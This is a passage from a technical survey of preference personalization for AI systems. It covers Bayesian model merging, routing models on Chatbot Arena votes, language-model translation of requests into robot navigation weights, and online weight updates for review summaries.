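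The only annotator in the human check was one of the authors, who chose between captions in two assigned roles, for a children's picture book (100 comparisons) and for a photography magazine (89). On new images, with the models' identities hidden, the picture-book model beat the equal merge 44 to 8, with 48 ties, and the magazine model beat the equal merge 84 to 7. In each role, the annotator also preferred that role's model to the other role's, by 89 to 5 for the picture book and 93 to 3 for the magazine. Because the annotator knew the hypothesis and was acting out a description, the check shows that BPM can work with a person's choices but gives little evidence about users with tastes of their own.

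### Why steadier weights can give less-liked outputs

Maximum likelihood uses the same choice model as BPM but has no prior, and returns the single best-fitting weight vector. Personas preferred its outputs on every task, but Shen and colleagues emphasize that BPM's proportions are steadier. They fitted each method to three samples of a persona's choices and summed the absolute differences between the resulting proportions, where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. With 100 comparisons, the averages for BPM and maximum likelihood were 0.47 versus 0.81 on summaries, 0.31 versus 0.98 on captions, and 0.39 versus 0.82 on stories.

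An equal merge would score a perfect 0 on this measure because it ignores the choices. BPM is steady partly because it, too, responds little to the choices until the evidence is strong, since averaging over all the plausible weights keeps its estimate near equal weights. That keeps the expected squared error low, but a persona choosing between two outputs judges only the outputs. If it wants shorter summaries, it will probably prefer a model that goes somewhat too far in that direction to one that has barely moved from equal weights.

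A further experiment supports this explanation. Shen and colleagues mixed the maximum-likelihood proportions with equal ones, using the amount of mixing that best predicted held-out choices. The original proportions had beaten BPM in 55% of decided cases on captions and 57% on stories, but the mixed ones won only 42% and 45%. On summaries, that amount was smaller and made little difference. The results for penalized regression are also consistent with the explanation. With 100 comparisons, its proportions were steadier than BPM's on summaries and stories, and its outputs were less popular.

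The strongest competing merging method was *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), an online method that Shen and colleagues adapted to a fixed set of choices. Unlike BPM, it allows negative proportions, so a merge can move away from a specialist's behavior. Negative proportions require a slightly different way of merging, but BPM still lost when both methods used it. Spectral Souping's success doesn't seem to depend on accurate weights. With ten comparisons of summaries, its proportions differed between samples by 1.83 out of a possible 2, yet personas preferred its outputs to BPM's in 68% of decided cases.

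BPM could also be losing some wins because it uses the weights as proportions. On captions, Shen and colleagues compared its merges with the individual specialists, the equal merge and 20 random merges, scoring all of them with the weights BPM had inferred. In 125 of 126 cases, a single specialist scored higher than BPM's merge, so the second assumption fails on this task, at least for the weights BPM infers.

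However, deploying the highest-scoring candidate might not please the user. When the researchers tried this on summaries with 100 comparisons, the chosen candidate won only about 38% of decided cases against the equal merge, while BPM won 92%. The inferred score seems to be a poor guide when a system maximizes it, and merging may protect against the score's errors.

They also trained two new summarization models directly on the weighted rewards, without merging. The ward clinician preferred the new model to BPM's merge in 59% of decided cases, with a 95% interval from 36% to 77%, and the emergency doctor preferred it in 49%. For these two personas, there is no clear sign that merging made the summaries worse.

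### Intervals that hardly narrow

The posterior gives a range of plausible values for each weight as well as an average. In simulations, BPM's 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These intervals are for each weight divided by the temperature, the ratio that determines the choices.

This accuracy mainly confirms that the calculation works and is little evidence of how much BPM had learned. The simulation drew the true weights and temperatures from BPM's own prior and the choices from its own choice model, so Bayes' rule guarantees 90% coverage on average, whether or not the answers are informative. Intervals from the prior alone, which ignore the answers, covered 89.8% and 89.9%. They were also slightly narrower, with an average width of 0.171, compared with 0.176 and 0.191 for BPM.

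The temperature prior helps explain this. Half of the simulated users have a temperature above 2 and pick the better output less than 62% of the time even on the clearest pairs, so 25 of their answers provide very little information. Real users may be more consistent. But in a wider set of simulations, some with temperatures as low as 0.5 and up to 100 comparisons, the average intervals for the weights themselves were 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's.

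Coverage was less reliable when the prior was wrong. Doubling the Dirichlet parameter, which pulls the estimates towards equal weights, reduced coverage to between 71% and 77%. Averaging coverage over dimensions can also hide the most important errors. In one simulation, each user had three weights of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 split among the other dimensions. Coverage on stories was between 81.1% and 81.4%, which is about what it would be if the intervals caught all 13 small weights and missed all three large ones (13 out of 16, or 81.3%).

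Users with a single weight of 0.8 show the same pattern. The intervals apparently almost always missed that weight, the one that mattered most to these users. Coverage across the three tasks ranged from 93.6% to 96.6%, above the 90% target, but this is close to what missing only the large weight every time would give (93.8% with 16 dimensions and 96.6% with 29).

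## Chatbot Arena votes and the value of knowing a user's weights

After 100 comparisons, BPM was often still unsure of a user's weights. How much this matters depends on what a platform would gain by knowing them exactly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this gain from votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the public website enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers fit a model of what voters like, use it to simulate users with known weights (which they call tastes), and compare several ways of serving those users.

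### Thirteen features, accuracy and the model itself

The data are 128,317 English-language votes on 105 models, cast from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. Voters could pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad.

Each answer has thirteen measured features. They are its length, reading ease, numbers of ordered lists, bulleted lists, headers and bold passages, and whether it contains a table, emoji or link, has a positive or negative tone, or sounds assertive or tentative. A language model also scores its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. For user $i$, prompt $p$ and an answer from model $m$, the utility is

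$$V_{ipm} = w_{ip}\cdot x_{pm} + u_{ip}\cdot z_m + \delta_m - a_{ip}\,L(s_{pm}),$$

leaving out a small correction for the answer's position on the screen. Here $x$ holds the thirteen features. The vector $z$ holds three attributes of the model, namely its benchmark score, how much text it can read at once, and whether it reasons before answering. The term $\delta_m$ is the model's remaining general appeal, and $L(s)$ is the loss from an accuracy score $s$ below 10.

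Each feature weight in $w$ is the sum of a population average, a shift that depends on the prompt, and a personal deviation. The deviations follow bell curves centred on zero, and the fit estimates each curve's width. The feature weights can be negative, as in PReF, but the accuracy weight $a$ cannot, so no user in the model prefers an answer for being less accurate.

The probability of a vote for answer A is

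$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}+e^{V_0}},$$

where $V_0$ is the value of rejecting both. Among voters who don't reject both, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1. Utility differences are therefore log-odds.

Accuracy has the largest effect, mostly at the low end of the scale. An average user picks an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but picks a perfect answer over one scored 7 in only 57%. Users agree much less about style than about accuracy. The table shows the weights for an average prompt.

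| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation between users | Users with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | about 52% |

A platform that used only the averages would treat links as nearly irrelevant. But a user who likes links one standard deviation more than average would pick an answer with a link over the same answer without one about 81% of the time.

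### Differences between users without repeat votes

Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person. They can still measure differences between people because voters have the option to reject both answers.

Suppose half of all voters love tables and half hate them. A table adds 2 to an answer's utility for the first group and subtracts 2 for the second, and everything else is worth 0, including rejecting both answers. When only one answer has a table, 43% of voters choose it, 29% choose the plain answer and 29% reject both. The percentages would be the same if all voters shared the same mild liking for tables. The results differ when both answers have tables. Then 43% of the divided voters reject both, compared with 25% if everyone shared the mild liking, because the voters who hate tables have no plain answer to choose.

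Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If everyone had the same tastes, the ratio of votes between two options would not depend on which other options were available. Caoui (2025) relied on the same principle in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, which fits a similar model to the same two data releases.

The method recovers how tastes vary across the population, but not the tastes of any particular voter. It also can't distinguish a lasting taste from a passing one. If every voter loved tables on half of their visits and hated them on the other half, the votes in the example would look the same. In that case, a platform would gain nothing by remembering what a user chose last time.

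Repeat votes by the same people could separate these cases, but the data contain few of them. Across all languages, Caoui counts 106,134 votes from 49,382 users in the 2024 release, about two each. The 2025 release has 135,634 votes from 115,372 sessions, but it doesn't show which sessions belong to the same user. LMArena (2025), the platform's own description of that release, adds that votes in a session generally come from one person continuing with one topic, so even a session with many votes is weak evidence of what that person will want next week. Users of the site normally cast few votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in the first nine months or so.

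Caoui does use the links that exist between votes, by requiring all votes under one identifier to share the same personal deviations. Depending on the specification, his standard deviations are 0.85 to 0.97 for tables and 0.81 to 1.18 for emoji, broadly similar to the newer study's 0.78 and 0.99. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but with so few votes per person, most of his evidence must also come from differences between voters.

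An older Arena release identifies some heavy users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, and 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. Many of the disagreements are probably noise rather than differences in taste, because each person had submitted an average of only 59 different prompts and their votes had to rank up to 20 models. The large gap between the two methods, which were applied to the same votes, also suggests noise.

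### What full knowledge of the user is worth

For the simulation, Fradkin and colleagues took 4,916 Arena prompts, collected one answer per prompt from each of ten models, and drew 1,000 users from the fitted distribution of tastes. The baseline always serves Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility.

A router selects which model's answer a user gets. The prompt router uses the prompt and all ten answers to pick the one an average user would like best. It beats the baseline 54% of the time, with an average gain of 0.25 in log-odds. The user-by-prompt router also uses the user's tastes. It beats the baseline 65% of the time, with an average gain of 0.81, so adding the user's tastes accounts for 69% of that gain.

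That share depends on what the platform already has. If it knows users' tastes but must assign each user a single model for all prompts, without seeing any answers, it gets only 30% of the full gain. It would still assign 53% of users a different model from the one that suits the average user best.

Part of the benefit comes from having ten answers to choose from. The researchers drew nine more answers per prompt from Gemini 2.5 Pro and had both routers choose among its ten answers. The router with access to the user's tastes gained 0.55, about two thirds of its gain from ten different models. The router without access did slightly better with ten Gemini answers than with ten models (0.32 against 0.25), so variety among models helped only when the user's tastes were known. A company that had only one model but knew the user's tastes could get much of the benefit by generating several answers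 and choosing among them.

These win rates are predictions, since nobody voted on the routers' selections. The same fitted model simulates the users and scores the routers' selections, so a router gets credit for catering to a preference even when the model has estimated that preference wrongly. On held-out votes, the model's predicted probabilities were close to the observed shares, though somewhat overconfident for the most lopsided pairs. When Fradkin and colleagues redrew the estimated preferences to reflect sampling error, the user-by-prompt router still beat the prompt router in nearly every draw.

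The votes cover models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. Fradkin and colleagues accept that the exact gains will soon be out of date. They see their main contribution as the method, which any platform with user feedback could apply.

### Forty choices instead of perfect knowledge

A real platform has to learn a user's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulate this with Bayes' rule, using the distribution of tastes among Arena voters as the prior. The estimate for a new user therefore starts at the average taste, whereas PReF starts from indifference. The posterior covers the sixteen personal deviations (for thirteen features and three model attributes) and the accuracy weight, which can take eleven values.

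In each round, the simulated user sends a new prompt and compares two answers. One comes from the model that currently looks best for this user and the other from a randomly chosen model, so the platform does no active query selection. The platform then updates its posterior over the user's tastes and routes by the posterior average. The average is enough for routing because utility is linear in the tastes, so an answer's expected utility depends only on their average.

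The test used 200 simulated users and 800 new prompts. Before any feedback, the router beat the baseline 53% of the time. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between the prompt router and the user-by-prompt router. Forty comparisons closed 58% of it and raised the win rate to 60%.

The estimates of individual tastes are much rougher than these figures suggest. In a related simulation, where users compared answers from random pairs of models, the correlation between estimated and true tastes averaged 0.23 after ten choices and 0.39 after forty. Routing can still work with rough estimates because it only needs to identify a better answer, which often depends on a few strong tastes. Choosing the challenger at random probably slows learning, since many pairs will differ little on the features whose weights are still uncertain.

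These estimates assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. If part of the estimated variation comes from changes in mood or task, forty choices will recover less than 58% of the gap, and the gap itself will be smaller. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights hardly improved predictions for real users, which is a reason for caution, although their reward model may have missed the features that Arena voters disagree about, such as links and emoji.

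The router in this test also generates ten answers to serve one. Choosing the model first avoids the extra answers but loses most of the benefit. With tastes learned from forty choices and answer features predicted from the prompt, the router wins 54% of the time. With predictions from the prompt alone, it wins 50%. One obstacle is that a model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot. For an average user, the standard deviation between repeated answers is 0.56, about the same as the 0.54 for a model's lasting advantage on a particular prompt.

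### Putting the tastes into words

A platform can also tell one model what the user likes instead of switching models. Fradkin and colleagues created 100 simulated users and turned each user's strongest deviations from the average into at most four plain instructions. The first user's instructions were to give a short answer with measured claims and no links or emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each of 100 prompts once without instructions and once with each user's instructions.

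The personalized answer beat a fresh answer without instructions 68% of the time, with an average gain of 1.1. As a control, the researchers also scored each answer by the tastes of the other 99 users, and the average gain was −0.01. For a user with average tastes, the personalized answer won 49% of the time. The improvement was therefore specific to the intended user. PReF's human study lacked this control.

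However, the result for other users adds little to the result for average tastes. Utility is linear in tastes, and the other users' deviations from the average largely cancel out, so their average gain must be close to that of a user with average tastes. Both results show that, under the fitted model, the instructions neither help nor harm users in general.

Something similar applies to the 68%. If the model infers that a user dislikes links and Gemini follows an instruction to leave them out, the score rises automatically. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether Gemini follows the instructions without making its answers less accurate. It did, and changes in accuracy contributed little to the gain.

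The table compares the main strategies by their predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro without instructions. The users and prompts differ between some rows, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

| Strategy | Tastes | Answers generated per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer for the prompt | Unknown | 10 | 54% |
| Best answer for the user and prompt | Learned from 40 choices | 10 | 60% |
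| Best answer for the user and prompt | Known | 10 | 65% |
| One model per user | Learned from 40 choices | 1 | 53% |
| One model per user | Known | 1 | 55% |
| Gemini with instructions | Known | 1 | 68% |
| Best model for the user, with instructions | Known | 1 | 72% |
| Best of six models' answers, with and without instructions | Known | 12 | 77% |

Instructions work at least as well as selecting among ten models' answers, and they cost much less. This fits Rezk and colleagues' finding that putting examples of a user's past choices in the prompt worked better than using a personal reward.

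Links account for 42% of Gemini's gain from instructions, more than any other feature. Only about 4% of the answers in the voting data contain a link, and the choice model assigns a link the same value whether or not it works. A language model that adds links on request may invent some of them. If links were worth nothing, the user-by-prompt router would win 64% of the time and instructions 61%, putting the router ahead instead of behind.

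Instructions also help when the platform knows a user's tastes imperfectly. The gain was 0.20 after 5 rounds of learning, 0.37 after 10, 0.57 after 20 and 0.71 after 40, which is 63% of the gain with known tastes. Part of the shortfall comes from the rule for writing instructions, which ignores any deviation from the average taste smaller than 0.35. With little evidence, the posterior stays close to that average, so fewer deviations are large enough to produce an instruction. After 40 rounds, users received an average of two instructions, compared with three when the platform knew their tastes.

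## A navigation robot that turns written requests into rules and then into weights

A robot whose policy takes weights as input needs written requests converted into weights, unlike the chat model in the Arena simulations, which followed written instructions directly. In 2023, Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT produce one weight vector per request, but its estimates were often far from the experts'. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) divides the conversion into three steps and lets the weights depend on the robot's surroundings.

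### From a request to four numbers

Suppose a shopper tells the robot to keep clear of people. A vision-language model first turns the camera image into a structured description. It lists the objects in view with their rough distances, whether anyone is present, the lighting (bright, gentle or low) and the type of room, and it adds a sentence or two about the scene. A language model then reads this description, the request and the stored rules, and writes a new rule, for example that the robot should keep as far as possible from people in a supermarket. A second language model picks out the rules that apply to the current scene and converts them into weights. In symbols,

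$$C_t = V(o_t), \qquad R_t = U(f_t, C_t, R_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda_t = P(C_t, R_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the image, $C_t$ the description, $f_t$ the request, $R_t$ the set of rules and $\lambda_t$ the weight vector. The vector has four entries, for efficiency (a short route), distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. In the robot trials, the weight on distance from people was at least 0.8 whenever the camera showed someone. A policy conditioned on the weights, which the researchers trained beforehand, does the driving.

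Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the four need not sum to 1. Their sizes matter as well as their ratios, because the reward also covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, whatever the user wants. Four weights of 0.8 therefore presumably make the robot sacrifice more progress towards the goal than four weights of 0.2.

### Rules for particular settings

Before adding a rule, the language model checks whether the rule conflicts with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. If the user refines an earlier request, the model rewrites the matching rule. If a new request contradicts a stored rule, the model replaces the old rule with a new one. It stores an explanation with each rule. The rules are ordinary sentences, so users can read and edit them.

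The methods in earlier sections estimate one set of weights per user. Rules let a user's weights vary by setting, so the robot can drive slowly in a dim bedroom and fast in an empty kitchen. A single set of weights would force a compromise between the two. Learning the weights for each setting separately from comparisons would take many questions, because four room types, three light levels and the presence or absence of people already give 24 settings, or 96 weights, before counting objects. One sentence about driving slowly in low light covers eight of those settings.

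A request to keep clear of people hardly needs a context, because a permanently high weight on distance from people would probably have little effect in an empty room. Context matters more for speed and efficiency, which affect every trip.

Other systems also have reason to adjust weights to the situation. *Drive My Way* (2026) sets a car's weights on safety, efficiency and comfort from both the instruction and the traffic scene. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed the PRISM ratings and found that chat users' weights vary by topic. On average, users rated an answer 5.56 points higher out of 100 when it was one standard deviation longer than the others, and this increase was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics.

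### Translation errors on 27 scenes

To test the translation, Sethuraman and colleagues wrote target weight vectors by hand for 27 indoor scenes, using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. They ran the whole pipeline with four language models on images and requests from their user study, and measured how far the predicted weights were from the targets. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average error when the model could return any number from 0 to 1, and the second is the average error when it was limited to steps of 0.1. Gemini has no result for stepped output.

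| Model | Efficiency | Distance from obstacles | Distance from people | Speed | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

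The reported means differ slightly from plain averages across the four weights, but both rank the models in the same order. The choice of model mattered significantly more than the choice between continuous and stepped output. All four models came out between May 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do much better.

A system that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.33 if the three target values were equally common, and never more than 0.5. Mistral's error is clearly lower than this baseline. Gemini's error of 0.81 on distance from people is above the baseline's maximum, so Gemini must often have answered near the opposite end of the scale from the target. One possible reason is that the weight has little effect when nobody is in the room. Either end of the scale would then be a reasonable answer, but only one is scored as correct.

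The targets also limit what the test can show. The participants wrote the requests, but the researchers decided which numbers matched them. If someone asks the robot to give people some room, 0.5 and 1 are both plausible readings. A model that outputs 0.8 when the target is 1 has an error of 0.2, even if the robot would drive in much the same way with either number.

### What people rated and what the robot did

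In the user study, 24 participants looked at five pictures of indoor scenes and wrote how they wanted a robot to drive in each. The instructions asked them to cover route length, distance from people, distance from obstacles, and speed. Their requests therefore already matched the four weights, which makes them easier to translate than unprompted remarks.

Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate the rules that GPT-4o and Mistral had written from their requests. Mistral scored significantly higher than GPT-4o both for how easy its rules were to interpret (6.35 versus 6.08) and for its explanations (5.88 versus 5.29). The two models did not differ significantly in the relevance of the rules chosen in the last step or the clarity of that step's explanations. The study never used the resulting vectors to drive a robot. A rule that closely paraphrases the user's request will probably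 get a high rating even if the next model turns it into the wrong weights.

The researchers tested the driving separately, with a Toyota service robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. The robot drove a fixed route five times without a request and five times with each request.

| Place and request | Speed (m/s) | Distance from people (m) | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 |
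| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Office, drive slowly near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 |
| Kitchen, no request | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 |
| Kitchen, keep away from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 |
| Kitchen, drive efficiently | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 |
| Supermarket, no request | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 |
| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 |

Every request had its intended effect. Asking the robot to keep away from people increased its distance from them by 24% to 42%. In a further test in a supermarket, a request about fragile bottles increased its distance to them from 0.94 to 1.06 metres.

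The side effects were sometimes larger than the intended change. In the kitchen, the request for efficiency shortened the path by 9% but cut the speed by more than half. Dividing path length by speed gives a trip of about 33 seconds, compared with 14 seconds without a request. Few people who ask for efficiency would want a slower trip. The robot also stayed almost as far from people as it did when asked to keep away. The language model may have changed weights that the request didn't mention, or the policy may not be able to adjust one objective without affecting the others.

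The pipeline is also slow compared with these trips. Describing the scene takes 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 and computing the weights 3.3. The policy keeps driving in the meantime. But if someone walks into the aisle, the weights take about 13 seconds to reflect it, while the whole supermarket route takes about 12 seconds without a request. Until the weights are updated, only the policy's existing behaviour protects that person.

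### Where the meaning gets lost

Words such as "slightly" have no fixed position on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that architects spend on innovation, and varied only the degree word. The model set the share at 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", but typically at 45% for "moderately" and 70% for "drastically". Ten words produced only five typical values. When the request also stated the current share, the word's effect depended on that share. Strong words led to much larger increases than weak ones when the current share was 5% or less, but all ten words typically led to 80% when it was 75%. The model followed requests for an exact number correctly. These results are for one small model and one task, and Tabach hasn't yet checked the ordering of the words with people.

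Relative requests, such as "a bit slower", could be particularly difficult for the navigation robot. The model that sets the weights receives the scene and the rules but not the previous weights, so it has no record of how fast the robot was set to go before.

It also has to supply all four weights when the request concerns only one. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, have the language model suggest changes to the current weights instead, along with a mask showing which features the user was talking about. Their system learns from a spoken remark together with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. For each feature $i$, the new weight is

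$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1},$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the effect of the physical correction on the feature, $\mu_i$ is the change that the language model suggests, and $\sigma_i^2$ is large when it is unsure. The mask sets $\Lambda_i$, which is high for features that the user didn't mention. If the language model is also unsure about such a feature, its weight hardly moves.

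In simulation, remarks alone worked about as well as remarks and corrections together. The error in a robot-arm task was 0.043 with remarks alone, 0.044 with both and 0.102 with corrections alone. But when 15 non-expert users taught a simulated car, the combination was significantly more accurate than remarks alone. The simulated remarks mostly pointed to the obstacle, whereas real users often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. In the remarks-only version, the language model still received a description of the physical correction, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed it.

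Requests can also name several goals without saying how to trade them off. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how language models judge pairs of answers in this situation. In 1,345 pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion. They told the models not to pick a winner in such cases or invent weights, but six open-weight models with reasoning turned off still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs. Whenever a model chose the same answer regardless of which was shown first, that answer won on more criteria, as if all criteria had equal weight.

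Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgments. However, when the instructions left the trade-off open, the much newer GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 cases. These models were judging answers rather than setting weights, but a model in the robot's pipeline that also left its assumptions unstated could give users a trade-off they never asked for without telling them.

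The scene description determines which rules apply, so errors in it matter. On 70 test photographs, six vision-language models named the room correctly at least 97% of the time but recognized only 42% to 54% of the objects. A rule about glass bottles has no effect if the model misses the bottles. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that a model may also change the weights unexpectedly by reporting a person who isn't there or overlooking one who is. They suggest having several models check each other's output.

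A mistake in a rule can have lasting effects because the rule stays in memory. If a user who once asked for distance now says "stay close to me" while cooking, the model has to treat this as either an exception or a change of mind. If it chooses wrongly, it may delete a rule the user still wants. The model also fills in missing context from the camera, so a general wish expressed in the kitchen could become a rule for kitchens only. The researchers propose asking the user to resolve conflicts instead of leaving the decision to the model. Their evaluations don't measure how often the model edits or deletes the wrong rule.

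### Words compared with choices

More recently, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare possible outcomes of a transplant system, such as different levels of survival and fairness. Each person answered about 40 questions and could explain their choices in writing. Language models given both the choices and the explanations were no more accurate than linear weights fitted to the choices alone. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding on text tasks that weights inferred from choices work better than weights inferred from a description. An explanation might still help when a person has answered only two or three questions.

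Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether the importance people say they place on a quality predicts its weight when they score chat assistants' answers. The 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored answers from different models. The researchers chose a text measure for each quality, for example the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who considered a quality more important did not reliably give its measure more weight. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08.

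The measures seem to be part of the problem. Participants did tend to favour models that other people had rated highly on the qualities they cared about. A system that turns "be factual" into a weight on a poor measure of factuality could therefore infer the user's priority correctly and still reward the wrong answers.

Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and this held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. But using such feedback raised the accuracy of predicted rankings by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model shared by all users raised it by 1.11 points.

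Still, feedback in words is easy to give. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) found, in a ten-person study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, that it took significantly less physical and mental effort than traditional methods. Some systems therefore use language without relying on it for exact weights. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which helps users choose a language model, uses remarks such as "I need a cheap model" to steer its search towards matching models. It limits the influence of these remarks and learns the rest of the user's preferences from pairwise choices. In *LILO* (2025), a language model converts feedback into preference labels, and a separate statistical model learns from those labels.

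Users can correct the navigation robot's rules, but they have no comparable way to check the weights derived from those rules. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people in plain language what a system would infer from each choice. In one version, users can correct the inference about a dimension by picking one of five categories, from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each category stands for a fixed value, so the system doesn't have to guess how strong a word is. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections improved predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

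## Weights that change during use, in review summaries and chat assistants

A user gives the navigation robot explicit requests, which it stores as rules the user can edit. A review summarizer or chat assistant often gets only a rating or an irritated reply, and has to adjust its estimate of the user's weights a little each time. Most of the methods so far treat these weights as fixed, so every answer is evidence about the same numbers. But the weights may change over months of use, and old answers then become misleading.

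### One multiplicative step per summary

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) adapts summaries of product reviews to each shopper. Its reward dimensions are ten product aspects, which it finds by clustering 1.3 million sentences from Amazon beauty reviews. For each product, PREFER selects sentences that match the shopper's current weights without repeating one another, and a language model rewrites them as a summary. The shopper then gives the summary a single score between 0 and 1.

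PREFER subtracts a running average of the shopper's earlier scores, so a 0.6 counts as praise from a harsh rater and as criticism from a generous one. It then updates the weights by online mirror descent, which looks for new weights that fit the latest feedback but stay close to the old ones. With the measure of closeness that PREFER uses, this comes down to multiplying each weight by a factor and rescaling:

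$$w_k' = \frac{w_k \exp(\eta\, \tilde f\, z_k)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(\eta\, \tilde f\, z_j)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\tilde f$ is the score minus the running average, and $z_k$ is the share of the selected sentences' content that concerns aspect $k$. PREFER also keeps every weight above a small minimum.

Suppose a shopper's weights are 0.6 for scent and 0.4 for price, the step size is 0.5, and the feedback signal is −1 for scent and +1 for price. Multiplying 0.6 by $e^{-0.5}$ gives 0.364, and multiplying 0.4 by $e^{0.5}$ gives 0.659. Dividing both by their total, 1.023, gives new weights of about 0.36 for scent and 0.64 for price.

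PREFER's signals never have mixed signs, because it multiplies a single score by shares that can't be negative. But after rescaling, only the difference between the signals matters. PREFER's rule gives the same new weights if the step size is 1 and the shopper rates a summary entirely about price one point above their average.

A low score doesn't identify what the shopper wanted instead. If the summary was entirely about scent, PREFER's update lowers the scent weight and raises all the others by the same proportion. If the summary covered every aspect equally, the weights stay the same.

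### Quick reactions and overreactions

In the example, one remark reversed the shopper's priorities. That is the right response if their taste has changed, but not if they were buying a gift or clicked the wrong score. With a tenth of the step size, the same remark would move the weights only to (0.58, 0.42). A shopper whose taste had changed would then need to make ten such remarks to bring the weights to (0.36, 0.64).

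At a constant step size, an equal and opposite remark cancels a mistake exactly. But PREFER's steps shrink over time, so a later correction has less effect than the original mistake. Shrinking steps work well when the user's taste is fixed, because later ratings should only refine a good estimate, but they slow the response if the taste changes late. Very small weights also take longer to recover. A signal as strong as the one in the example raises a weight of 0.01 only to 0.03, and it takes five such signals to raise it above one half. PREFER's minimum weight limits this delay.

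Roy and colleagues measure drift as the total movement of the user's true weights from round to round:

$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1.$$

A complete switch from one aspect to another adds 2 to $V$, whether it happens overnight or over fifty rounds. Their theorem bounds the regret, which measures how much worse the estimated weights fit the feedback than the true weights do. For a constant step size and a user whose true weights stay above the minimum, the bound is

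$$\frac{B + L\,V}{\eta} + \frac{c^2}{2}\,\eta\,T,$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $c$ is the largest possible size of $\tilde f$, and $B$ and $L$ depend on the minimum weight. Larger steps reduce the first term, which reflects the cost of lagging behind the user. Smaller steps reduce the second, which reflects the cost of following every rating. The best step size therefore grows with the amount of drift, which the system doesn't know in advance. Roy and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the estimates approach the true weights.

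### Tests inside and outside PREFER's own aspects

Roy and colleagues tested drift by simulating a shopper whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. A version of PREFER that selects sentences with some randomness followed the change after a delay, while a version that always takes the highest-scoring sentences recovered less well. The researchers suggest that the second version got stuck on its early choices. If it keeps showing sentences about the old interest, it gets little feedback on the new one.

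The simulated shopper scored summaries using the same ten aspects that PREFER learns from, which makes the task easier. Three further tests used scores that were more independent and compared PREFER with a version whose weights never change.

| Source of the scores | Rounds | PREFER's average score | Gain over fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of one user's review history | 100 | 0.97 | 0.0016 |
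| Aspects from a different text encoder | 100 | 0.76 | 0.0047 |
| GPT-5-mini playing five personas | 20 | 0.37 | 0.0223 |

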